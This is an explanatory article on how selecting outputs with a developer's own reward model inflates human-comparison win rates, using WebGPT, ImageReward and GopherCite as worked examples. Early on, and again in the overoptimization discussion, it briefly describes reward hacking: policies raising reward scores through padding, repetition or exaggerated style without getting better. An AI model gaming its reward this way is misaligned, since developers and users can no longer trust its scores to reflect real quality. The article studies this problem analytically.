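# Human Comparisons of AI Outputs Chosen by the Developer's Own Reward Model

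## How a reward model comes to choose what judges see

Developers of AI systems that write text, draw images or translate often measure progress by asking people to compare two outputs for the same prompt, one from the new system and one from a rival or an older version, and say which is better. The share of comparisons that a system wins is its *win rate*. Many developers also train the system with a reward model, a program that predicts which outputs people will like. Some use the reward model again just before the comparison. The system produces several outputs for each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the judges see only the top one. The win rate then reflects both the effect of training on the system and the effect of selecting its outputs.

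### From human comparisons to a tuned policy

The generative model in this procedure is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. For each prompt $x$, it defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over possible outputs $y$, and each run draws one output from that distribution. Two runs on the same prompt usually give different outputs, one better than the other. An *unselected output* is a single random draw, shown regardless of its quality.

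In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) described the training procedure in a form that later work has largely kept. They started with a language model that had learned to summarise Reddit posts by imitating human-written summaries. They then paid people to pick the better of two summaries of the same post. They used these choices to train a *reward model*, which reads a post and a summary and gives the summary a numerical score. Training pushes the preferred summary's score above the other's.

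The scores have a precise meaning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical model for paired comparisons, the probability that people prefer output $y_1$ to output $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

A one-point gap between two scores corresponds to a predicted preference of about 73% for the higher-scoring output. Adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, so a single score does not measure how good an output is in absolute terms.

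Next comes the tuning. The policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

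where $\hat r$ is the learned reward model and the second term is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started as, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty is there because $\hat r$ only approximates what people want. If $u$ is an output's true usefulness, then $u = \hat r + \varepsilon$, with an error $\varepsilon$ that varies from output to output, and an optimiser that pushes hard on $\hat r$ will tend to find the outputs that $\hat r$ overrates. *Reward hacking* is the result: the score goes up through features that do not make the output better. Liu and colleagues mention repetition, padding and exaggerated style as typical signs.

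The last step is to test whether the tuning worked. The *judge* is the person or model whose preference the developer reports as the result. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to compare each policy's summaries with those the Reddit users had written themselves. Judges preferred the summaries of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, and those of an untuned model ten times its size 43% of the time. For these comparisons the researchers ran every model at temperature zero, which means the model takes the most probable next piece of text at each step. Each policy therefore produced one summary per post, so the reward model, which had already been used in tuning, had no summaries to choose among.

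### The second entry

In *best-of-n*, a developer draws $n$ outputs for one prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used it in *WebGPT*, for a version of the language model GPT-3 that answers questions by browsing the web. They drew 4, 16 or 64 answers to a question and kept the one that their reward model ranked highest. This method needs no further training, only more computing for each question.

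A small case shows how the selection works. Its scores come from a worked example in Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same main title as the survey.

1. The policy draws four answers to one prompt.
2. The reward model scores them 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.
3. The program keeps the answer that scored 0.7 and throws the other three away.
4. The judge sees the kept answer next to the rival's answer and votes.

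Lambert's full table has five prompts with four answers each. The average score is 0.51 for all twenty answers and 0.76 for the five selected. This rise comes from selection alone, since the policy's weights don't change. How many extra votes such a rise can win depends on $n$ and on how good the scores are.

The *scorer* is whatever ranks the candidates before judging, usually the developer's own reward model. Bhatnagar (2026) calls it the "picker" in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, a study of image generators. In that study's main comparisons, no picker that could run in practice also serves as a judge.

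The reward model is trained on votes of the same kind that the judges will cast, so it ranks answers by a prediction of how the judges will vote. When Nakano and colleagues compared WebGPT's answers with human-written ones, for example, they used the same procedure for judging as for collecting the reward model's training data. Selecting answers this way is not improper, and if the predictions track quality, the selected answers really are better. But a developer with a decent reward model should expect selection to raise its win rate even if the tuning achieved nothing. WebGPT's main systems used the reward model only to choose among answers, because the team left out reinforcement learning, which added little once best-of-n was in place.

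Best-of-n is also called "reranking" and, in the WebGPT paper, "rejection sampling". Lambert reserves "rejection sampling" for a different procedure, in which the developer fine-tunes the policy on the top-scoring outputs. Unlike best-of-n, this changes the policy's weights, so its effects are due to training, even though the same reward model ranks the same kind of candidates in both procedures.

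### Three claims behind one win rate

Suppose a developer shows judges the best of 64 outputs from its tuned policy against single outputs from the untuned one. Write $Q(\pi, n)$ for the judged quality of policy $\pi$ when the scorer picks from $n$ outputs, on a scale where differences add up. (Win rates do not add up in this way; Bradley–Terry scores do.) The comparison measures the left-hand side of

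$$Q(\text{tuned}, 64) - Q(\text{untuned}, 1) = \underbrace{Q(\text{tuned}, 1) - Q(\text{untuned}, 1)}_{\text{training gain}} + \underbrace{Q(\text{tuned}, 64) - Q(\text{tuned}, 1)}_{\text{selection gain}}$$

The *training gain* is the change in judged quality from changing the policy's weights while holding selection fixed. The *selection gain* is the change from choosing among outputs while holding the policy fixed. The judges' votes provide only one number, which isn't enough to determine both gains.

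An image generator's final test score gives little indication of whether its developers changed the policy or only chose among its outputs. GenEval is an automatic test of whether a picture contains the objects, colours and positions that the prompt asked for. Bhatnagar recounts that reinforcement learning raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on it from 0.63 to 0.95, while SANA 1.5 went from 0.81 to 0.96 because a program picked the best of 2,048 pictures per prompt.

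A win rate can show that the training improved the policy only if it measures a training gain, meaning that it compares the tuned and untuned policies on the same prompts, with either one random output from each or the same scorer and the same $n$ for both. A training gain reported without $n$ is incomplete, because Nakano and colleagues found that tuning helped slightly when single answers were compared and hardly at all when selected ones were. Under either arrangement, a comparison with another company's model cannot show that the training helped, because the two models also differ in size, data and much else.

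A more modest claim is that *the policy and the scorer together make a better system*. Selected outputs are the right ones to show judges for this claim, provided that users will get the same selection with the same $n$ and that the rival's outputs are chosen as they would be for its own users. The developer should also state how much computing the selection takes, because best-of-16 takes about sixteen times as much as a single output. In its September 2025 announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported results with and without selection separately. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, the model scored 77.2% as an average over single attempts. It scored 82.0% when the company ran several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke visible tests and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. Automatic tests, not human judges, graded the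 repairs, but a reader would want the same separation in a human comparison. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't work out how much more computing the extra 4.8 points took. They also can't tell how much of the gain came from the scoring model and how much from the filter that ran before it.

The remaining claim is that *the scorer picks well*. This can be tested by holding the policy fixed and comparing the scorer's choice with a random choice from the same batch of candidates. Lambert includes this control in fine-tuning exercises, pairing each run on reward-selected answers with a run on randomly selected ones. If the reward-selected run does not do better, either the reward model or the batch of candidates has no useful signal. Benchmarks give more indirect evidence. In most of the tests that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) assembled for *RewardBench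 2*, a reward model must find the one correct answer among four, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best model in their table averages 84.1 across six areas but scores only 66.3 on instructions with exact constraints, such as answering without a certain letter. They also found that benchmark scores correlate closely with best-of-n results.

Such a score does not prove that a reward model will choose well in any particular comparison. The benchmark's wrong answers come from many models, and some are wrong by design. In a best-of-n comparison, the reward model has to separate answers that all come from one policy, perhaps one already tuned against that same reward model. Liu and colleagues note that accuracy on the outputs a reward model saw in training does not guarantee accuracy on the outputs of a policy tuned against it. A reward model that picks answers well may also work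 poorly for training. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model with a high score can be a poor target for reinforcement learning if it and the policy descend from different base models.

### Two meanings of "not cherry-picked"

*Cherry-picking* means showing chosen outputs as if they were typical, whether a person or a program chose them. Authors often say that their samples are not cherry-picked. They may be referring to the prompts or to the outputs, since either can be chosen.

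The WebGPT paper prints an answer to the question of why people decided that certain words were "bad". According to the caption, the answer comes from the largest best-of-64 model and the question is a random one from the test set, "not cherry-picked". The caption is accurate, but the policy wrote 64 answers to that question, and the paper shows the one that the reward model scored highest. Nakano and colleagues seem to use "cherry-picked" to describe the choice of question, since elsewhere in the paper they apply it to two questions printed to show a success and a failure.

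A stricter usage applies random selection to outputs as well as prompts. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), a study of models that generate text without prompts, shows samples drawn uniformly at random from a fixed bank of 1,024, with no inspection or filtering. Without prompts, only the outputs can be randomly selected. *RSI-Master* (2026), a framework for experiments in automated model improvement, is stricter still about reporting. It lists "reporting only the winner from best-of-N inference" alongside keeping only lucky random seeds.

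The WebGPT caption openly states that the printed answer is the best of 64. That answer is a fair sample of what the policy and the reward model produce together, but a reader who overlooks "best-of-64" will mistake it for a sample of what the policy produces alone. Win rates can be misread in the same way. Using a thousand randomly chosen prompts protects against a lucky choice of questions, but the reward model still selects the answer to each question, which biases every comparison in the same direction.

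### Confounding, and four ways to deal with it

Statisticians call this kind of problem *confounding*. Two possible causes of a result change together, so nobody can tell from the result alone which one produced it. For example, Stiennon and colleagues' tuned models wrote better summaries but also longer ones, and judges might just have liked length. Length explained some of the judges' preference but not most of it. After the researchers controlled for length, the preference for the tuned models' summaries over the human-written ones fell by about 5%, and judges still preferred the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time.

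Selection confounds a comparison in the same way, but it is harder to adjust for afterwards because, unlike the length of a summary, it can't be measured from the text. A reader can't tell from an answer that it beat 63 others, or how bad the others were. The developer can adjust for selection only by keeping the discarded candidates or running the policy again.

Researchers and developers who accept all of this can still disagree about what to show the judges, mostly because they care about different claims. Some think judges should see what users will get. If a product uses best-of-n, a test without it doesn't measure the product customers use. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat services often use related techniques. Others want to know what the training did, so they think judges should see unselected outputs, with one random draw per prompt. A third group accepts selection as long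 as every system, including the rival, gets the same amount of it, which raises the question of whose scorer should choose. Still others see no need to restrict selection if the judge is separate from the scorer, because they consider a win with independent judges valid even when the reward model picked the candidates.

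## How large a preference selection alone can produce

The importance of these disagreements depends on how much selection alone can raise the win rate. Comparing a policy with itself measures this effect. For each prompt, the judge sees an unselected output on one side and the best of $n$ outputs on the other, the filtered side. Both outputs come from the same policy, so the training gain is zero and any win rate above 50% for the filtered side comes from selection.

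### When the scorer and the judge always agree

Suppose the scorer ranks outputs exactly as the judge would. Draw $n+1$ outputs from the policy and set one aside at random for the unselected side. The scorer picks the best of the other $n$. The filtered side loses only if the output set aside happens to be the best of all $n+1$, and the chance of that is $1/(n+1)$. The filtered side therefore wins with probability

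$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

which is 80% for $n=4$, 91% for $n=10$ and 98% for $n=64$.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives this argument and proves that $n/(n+1)$ is an upper limit. The true win rate can be lower because outputs can tie. For example, a policy might have only two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. With a large $n$, the filtered side nearly always shows the good output, but the unselected side also shows it half of the time. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate can't exceed 75%. The win rate falls short of $n/(n+1)$ by at most $(n-1)\delta/2$, where $\delta$ is the highest probability the policy gives to any single output. For long answers and detailed pictures, $\delta$ is tiny, so the formula is close to exact.

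So a perfect scorer with 64 candidates would make a policy beat itself almost every time. Real scorers are much worse than that.

### When they agree about two-thirds of the time

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model for images on about 137,000 human comparisons. Given two images for the same prompt, the model chose the one people preferred 65.14% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It predicted an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator would, since two trained annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time.

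Turning an agreement rate into a win rate takes a model of how scores and judgements vary together. A simple one gives each output two numbers. $S$ is the scorer's score. $J$ is the judge's value, meaning how much the judge who votes on the output likes it, including that person's own tastes and passing whims. The judge votes for the output with the higher $J$. Across random outputs for one prompt, $S$ and $J$ each follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their correlation is $r$, which is 0 if the score has nothing to do with the judge's taste and 1 if the two always match. (This $r$ is a single number, unlike the reward function $r(x,y)$ above.)

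The scorer and the judge agree about a pair of outputs when the gap in $S$ and the gap in $J$ have the same sign. For normal variables the probability of this is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

An agreement of 65.14% therefore corresponds to $r = \sin(0.1514\,\pi) \approx 0.46$.

Now let the scorer choose. Call the highest of the $n$ scores $M$, the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. On average $M$ is 1.03 for $n=4$, 1.54 for $n=10$ and 2.34 for $n=64$. The selected output's judge value is $rM$ plus a random remainder with variance $1-r^2$, which is the part of the judge's taste that the score misses. The unselected output's judge value is a fresh draw with mean 0 and variance 1. The gap between them has mean $rM$ and variance $(1-r^2)+1 = 2-r^2$, so the filtered side wins with probability

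$$P(\text{filtered side wins}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi\left(\frac{rM}{\sqrt{2-r^2}}\right)\right]$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $z$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible values of $M$. Setting $r=0$ gives one half, and setting $r=1$ gives $n/(n+1)$ again.

Predicted win rates of a policy against itself, by the scorer's pairwise agreement with the judge:

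| Candidates, $n$ | 60% agreement | 65.14% (ImageReward) | 70% agreement | Perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 63% | 67% | 80% |
| 10 | 63% | 70% | 75% | 91% |
| 16 | 65% | 72% | 78% | 94% |
| 64 | 70% | 79% | 85% | 98% |

With a scorer as good as ImageReward, outputs selected from an untuned policy should beat unselected outputs from the same policy 63% of the time at $n=4$, 70% at $n=10$ and 79% at $n=64$. Developers announce smaller win rates than these as progress. The returns diminish quickly, since going from 4 candidates to 64 takes sixteen times as much computing and adds roughly as many points as going from 1 to 4.

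A developer could also use selection to make up for a worse policy. Selection raises the average judge value by $r$ times the average of $M$, which is 1.07 standard deviations for ImageReward at $n=64$. Suppose a rival policy's outputs are better by that much on average and vary in quality as much as the developer's. Judges would prefer the developer's output only 22% of the time if they saw a single output from each policy, but they would split evenly if the developer showed the highest-scoring of 64. Even at $n=4$, selection could raise a policy's win rate from 37% to 50%.

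### Measurements with real images

Xu and colleagues ran two experiments that can be compared with these predictions. In the first, they chose prompts with 9, 25 or 64 images each from DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion users' prompts and images. ImageReward picked its top three images from each pool. Other methods, including random choice, picked three from the same pool, and three annotators ranked the picks. The annotators ranked ImageReward's picks above the random ones in 77.1% of comparisons on average, and above those of three older automatic scorers in 66% to 70%.

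The 77.1% figure averages over pools of three sizes and includes second and third choices, which are usually weaker than the first, so it is not a best-of-64 result. For one top-three pick against one random image, the normal model predicts about 70%, averaged over the three pool sizes. For three picks against three random images, judged as sets, it predicts about 81%, because some of the luck cancels out over three images. The measured figure lies between the two. It confirms that the effect is large but tests the model only loosely.

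The second experiment, in an appendix, is much closer to a policy competing against itself. The policy was Stable Diffusion v1.4 without preference tuning. For each prompt, a reward model chose the best of 64 images, and annotators ranked that image alongside the baseline's image and images from other methods. Xu and colleagues did this with ImageReward and two competing reward models, HPS and PickScore, using real users' prompts and deliberately hard benchmark prompts. They had also measured how often each reward model agreed with people on the same test pairs, so the normal model can predict all three win rates.

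| Scorer | Agreement with people | Predicted win rate, best-of-64 | Measured, users' prompts | Measured, benchmark prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 60.8% | 71% | 67% | 69% |
| PickScore | 62.8% | 75% | 72% | 73% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 79% | 73% | 74% |

The model ranks the scorers correctly, but its predictions are two to five points too high for all of them. The error is largest for ImageReward, perhaps partly because the test pairs came from the same annotation project as ImageReward's training data, which could inflate its agreement rate.

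Even the measured figures are large compared with the gain from training in the same experiment. Xu and colleagues also tuned Stable Diffusion directly against ImageReward, using a method called ReFL. Single images from the tuned policy beat the untuned baseline 58% of the time on users' prompts and 59% on the benchmark. In the normal model, an untuned policy gets 57% by choosing between two candidates and 61% by choosing among three. So tuning helped about as much as letting the scorer choose from two or three images, and choosing from 64 helped far more. ReFL is an early method, and training can do better, as reinforcement learning did for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score. But anyone who had compared the best of 64 tuned images with single untuned ones in 2023 would have credited tuning for a win that was mostly due to selection.

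The figure is smaller for text. WebGPT's best-of-64 answers beat its unselected answers 68% of the time. Under the normal model, a scorer that agrees with the judge on 59% of pairs would produce this rate.

### What the normal model leaves out

One likely reason for the overestimates is that agreement varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose a scorer agrees with judges 80% of the time on half of the prompts and 50% of the time, which is chance, on the other half. Its average agreement is 65%, like ImageReward's. At $n=64$, its picks win 94% of the time on the first half and 50% on the second, or 72% overall. If its agreement were 65% on every prompt, they would win 78% of the time. The win rate rises less with each further increase in agreement, so the high-agreement prompts don't make up for the low-agreement ones.

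A second reason is that scorers may be worse at identifying the best outputs than the worst. The normal model treats both tasks as equally hard because the bell curve is symmetrical. Xu and colleagues asked annotators to name the best and worst of eight images for each of 371 prompts. ImageReward's highest-ranked image was the annotators' favourite for 39.6% of the prompts, and its lowest-ranked image was their least favourite for 49.1%. Guessing would get 12.5% on each. HPS and PickScore show nearly the same gap. Best-of-n depends on identifying the best output, but an average over all pairs gives equal weight to identifying the worst.

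A hypothetical case shows how poorly average agreement can predict the win rate. A scorer ranks outputs as the judge would, except for the 1% that the judge considers worst, which it scores highest. The scorer and the judge agree on 98% of random pairs, so the normal model predicts a win rate of about 98% at $n=64$. But a batch of 64 has a 47% chance of containing at least one of the bad outputs, and whenever it does, the scorer picks a bad one. The actual win rate is therefore 52%.

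Real scorers are unlikely to fail that badly, but Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a milder version of the problem. They trained ten reward models on preference data in which they had flipped different shares of the labels. Each model in turn served as the true judge while the others acted as scorers. Scorers with higher agreement tended to get more of the achievable gain from best-of-n, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but scorers with similar agreement could produce quite different gains. Some results also fell well outside the relationship predicted by normally distributed quality plus independent normal noise, which is the model used here in other units. (They numerically solved an integral for the agreement rate, and the arcsine formula is its closed form.)

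In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) concluded from the same kind of model that more selection could never reduce true quality if independent normal noise were the scorer's only fault. They observed reductions, so either the noise has a different distribution or the scorer also has other kinds of faults.

The formula needs the scorer's agreement rate on pairs drawn from the policy it will filter, but the available rate, like a benchmark score, may also come from other outputs. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure a scorer's error as its disagreement with the true ranking on pairs of the policy's own outputs. They argue that this suits best-of-$n$ better than the usual squared error between scores, since doubling every score changes the squared error but not which output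 is chosen. Without assuming normal distributions, they show that if the pairwise error is small, best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ reaches the best win rate that any method could guarantee from the same information. If $n$ is too large, the scorer's mistakes dominate the selection.

The table is a rough guide, and its figures are probably a few points too high at $n=64$. I don't expect the same error at $n=4$, where the choice depends less on the extremes.

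### The optimizer's curse

The scorer's own numbers can't replace these win rates, because selection inflates them. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for a company that estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest tends to be too high, because picking it favours projects whose value was overestimated. If three projects are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten projects it averages 1.54, which is also the average of $M$ for $n=10$.

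Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof in one line. Write $V$ for an estimate and $\mu$ for a true value, and let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_{i'} \;\ge\; V_{i'} - \mu_{i'}$$

The first step holds because no option is worth more than the best one, and the second holds because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. If the estimates are unbiased, the last expression averages zero, so the first expression can't average less than zero.

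The proof holds even when the company chooses the best project. If the three projects are really worth −1, 0 and 1, the company picks the best one 73% of the time, but the winning estimate is still too high by 0.54 on average. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the 0.54 figure, replacing the 0.22 that a simulation error produced in the original article. The curse therefore fades more slowly than first reported as the projects' true values move apart.

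For best-of-n, the projects are the candidate outputs and the estimates are their scores. Gao and colleagues show that if a score is the judge's value plus independent normal noise, the gain in score from selection splits between value and noise in proportion to their variances. The value's share is $r^2$. At ImageReward's level of agreement this is 0.21, so the selected output's score rises by about five points for every point of real improvement.

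In the best-of-64 experiment, the baseline images for users' prompts had an average ImageReward score of 0.11. The images selected by PickScore averaged 0.70, and those selected by ImageReward averaged 1.34. The gain on ImageReward's own score was therefore about twice as large when ImageReward made the selection, but annotators preferred the two sets to the baseline almost equally often, 73% and 72% of the time.

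Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and to shrink noisier estimates more. Done correctly, this removes the curse. A reward model that fits human votes well already does some of this, since training pushes it to give similar scores to outputs it can't distinguish. How much exaggeration remains depends on the reward model and on how closely the candidates resemble its training data. If all the candidates for a prompt are equally noisy, shrinking their scores by the same factor reduces the exaggeration in the winning score without changing which output wins. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe best-of-n as subject to the closely related *winner's curse* in auctions, and show that real quality can eventually fall as $n$ grows.

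### How far selection moves the policy

By changing which outputs people see, selection creates a new distribution over outputs. The usual measure of the distance between this distribution and the original is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same quantity as the penalty term in reward-model tuning. It asks how many times likelier selection has made each output, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the outputs that selection returns. Beirami and colleagues prove that

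$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi\right) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi^{(n)}$ is the same policy with best-of-n selection, and the logarithm is natural.

The formula follows from the outputs' ranks. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's outputs that score below a given output. For a random output, $u$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, so selection multiplies the probability of an output of rank $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$. Over selected outputs, $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/n$, so the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ is $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - (n-1)/n$.

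This calculation assumes that no two outputs tie. Earlier papers, including Stiennon and colleagues', treated the result as exact, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. For the policy with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the policy rarely repeats itself, but when Beirami and colleagues asked a small language model for the capital of France, the bound was already loose at around 20 candidates.

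The bound is 0.64 for $n=4$, 1.40 for $n=10$ and 3.17 for $n=64$. At 64 candidates, selection makes the outputs it returns about 24 times more likely, as a geometric mean. The bound is the same however good the scorer is. Choosing the picture with the largest file size could move the policy as far as choosing with ImageReward, even though the judges might not prefer the selected pictures.

Because the distance grows only with the logarithm of $n$, it also limits how much selection can raise scores. The normal model assumes that extreme scores are very rare, but some reward models may give a few outputs enormous scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) covers a broad family of such cases, using a parameter $\theta$ that is smaller when extreme scores are more common. The average score of the selected output can grow no faster than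 about $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. This limit is the square root of $\log n$ for the tails of a normal distribution, where $\theta$ is 2, and $\log n$ for the fatter tails of an exponential distribution, where $\theta$ is 1. In the exponential case, going from 4 candidates to 64 could triple the score.

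## The view that judges should see what users will get

Selecting answers with a reward model can raise a win rate by more than training does, and some developers think this needs no correction. If a product writes 64 answers to every question and shows only the one its reward model ranks highest, users never see the other 63. A test that shows judges one of the 64 at random mostly measures the quality of answers users won't read, and a company that used such a test to choose between two products could easily choose the worse one.

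The boundary between a policy and its filter is also somewhat arbitrary. Every generative model needs a rule for turning probabilities into an output, and developers freely adjust that rule. Nakano and colleagues used human evaluations to set WebGPT's sampling temperature, which controls how often the model takes a less likely word, and nobody would ask them to undo that before a test. On the deployment view, best-of-n is another such rule, though it takes much more computation.

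Some systems don't work without their filter. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a dialogue agent from DeepMind. For each reply, Sparrow samples four answers without evidence and four that draw on web searches, and its reward models pick one of the eight. That pick also determines whether the user sees supporting evidence, so a developer who removed the reward models would need another way to decide. Even the baseline version of Sparrow's tuned policy chooses between two answers, one with evidence and one without. The filter also affects later turns, because each reply becomes part of the context for the next. A draft picked at random on the third turn would still follow two replies that the filter chose.

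The argument is strongest for safety filters. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google dialogue model that discards any candidate reply its safety classifier scores below a threshold. If judges rated the discarded replies too, the test would overstate how often users see unsafe replies.

### WebGPT's two human tests

WebGPT is the founding example of judging filtered answers, although in 2021 it was a research system, not a product. The model uses a text-only web browser. At each step it reads a written summary of the current page and its past actions, then issues a command, such as running a search, following a link or quoting a passage. The quoted passages become the references for its final answer. Nakano and colleagues wanted references because judges can check whether a source supports a claim much more easily than they can research the claim from scratch.

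Contractors recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of answering questions with the browser, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a method called *behaviour cloning*. Most questions came from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for plain explanations. Contractors also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the team trained the reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons.

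In the main tests, the largest policy answered each question 64 times, a number the team chose to make efficient use of computing. With a fixed amount of computing per question, a developer can run a large model a few times or a small model many times. Nakano and colleagues compared these options using a separate reward model, trained on a different part of the data, because human judgements were expensive and noisy, and the reward model that made the selection would have scored its own picks too high. The efficient combinations used a moderate amount of selection: 4 answers for a model with 760 million parameters, 16 for one with 13 billion and 64 for one with 175 billion. A company planning a product would choose the number of answers in much the same way.

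In one test, judges compared WebGPT's answers with those of the demonstrators, who had used the same browser. The procedure, also used to collect the reward model's training data, asked judges to rate the trustworthiness of the references and mark how well each claim was supported before giving an overall verdict. A comparison took about ten minutes on average. Even so, two judges agreed only 73% of the time. Judges preferred WebGPT's answer 56% of the time, with ties counted as half a win.

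The other test compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answer to each question. Reddit users rarely cite sources, so Nakano and colleagues removed all citations and references to keep judges from telling which answer was WebGPT's. They also hired new contractors who had never seen the detailed instructions, and asked them only which answer was more accurate, easier to follow and more useful to the person asking. These judges preferred WebGPT's answer 69% of the time. An earlier question-answering system, which used far less computing, was preferred over Reddit answers 23% of the time.

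This test followed the deployment view in using new contractors, who probably resembled ordinary readers more than the trained judges did, but it removed the references that WebGPT's users would have seen. Nakano and colleagues put more trust in the comparison with the demonstrators, because factual errors are hard to spot without references and short instructions leave it unclear what the judges are rewarding. Many Reddit questions also attract only a few low-effort answers, which makes the 69% figure less impressive.

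### Where the 56% came from

The team also compared its own systems with one another. One of these comparisons produced the 68% win rate for best-of-64 answers over single answers from the same cloned policy. In another, judges preferred single answers from a policy tuned by reinforcement learning to those from the cloned policy 58% of the time.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how WebGPT would have done against the demonstrators without its filter. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a win rate $p$ corresponds to a difference of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$:

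$$\underbrace{\log\tfrac{0.56}{0.44}}_{\text{selected vs. demonstrators}} - \underbrace{\log\tfrac{0.68}{0.32}}_{\text{selected vs. unselected}} \approx 0.24 - 0.75 = -0.51$$

A difference of −0.51 corresponds to a win rate of about 37%, so without the filter the policy would probably have lost to the people it had learned to imitate instead of beating them. This estimate assumes that the judges applied the same standards in both comparisons and that the Bradley–Terry model fits, but it would have to be 13 points too low to change the conclusion. The same calculation for the Reddit answers gives about 51% instead of 69%, but that estimate is less reliable because different judges worked under different instructions.

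Nakano and colleagues took the 56% figure as evidence that human feedback was essential, since a model trained only to imitate people should not normally outperform them. That seems right, but this system did not use reinforcement learning. Apart from some tuning of settings, the feedback improved the outputs the judges saw without changing the policy's weights.

Reinforcement learning did change the weights, and its 58% is a real but small training gain. In the normal model from the previous section, a scorer good enough to produce 68% at $n=64$ produces 58% at $n=4$, so the tuning helped about as much as choosing among four answers. The team first saw a larger gap between the tuned policy and the cloned one, then closed much of it by choosing a better training length and temperature for the cloned policy. A less careful team could therefore have reported a larger gain from the same tuning.

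Why did selection do so much better than tuning against the same reward model? Nakano and colleagues offer several possible reasons:

- The web is unpredictable. A system that makes 64 attempts can visit many more sites and then judge what it found with hindsight.
- The reward model had learned mostly from answers by cloned policies, with and without selection, so it may have been harder for selection to exploit than for reinforcement learning.
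- Reinforcement learning needs careful adjustment of its settings, and best-of-n doesn't.

The first reason, if correct, supports the deployment view, because it means selection did more than pick a lucky draft. The winning answer benefited from a wider search than any single attempt could make. But that search took 64 browsing sessions of up to 100 actions each for one answer. The team suggests that tuning added so little on top of selection because both methods optimize against the same imperfect reward model, and because tuning leaves less variety to choose from.

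### GopherCite, LaMDA and Sparrow

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) reports results for selected and unselected answers side by side. Its system, GopherCite, is a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. It searches Google, writes many answers from different search results and shows the user the one its reward model scores highest. Human raters decided whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. The table gives the share of questions on which an answer passed both tests. Natural Questions is a collection of factual search queries, and "supervised" means the policy had learned from highly rated examples, without reinforcement learning.

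| Policy | Natural Questions, first answer | Natural Questions, selected | ELI5, first answer | ELI5, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 50.4% | 80.0% (best of 64) | 36.4% | 57.9% (best of 64) |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 74.8% (best of 64) | 46.3% | 66.9% (best of 16) |

Each figure has a 90% margin of error of six to eight points. The gains from selection are still clear, at 14 to 30 points. Reinforcement learning raised the quality of first answers by about 10 points on both sets of questions.

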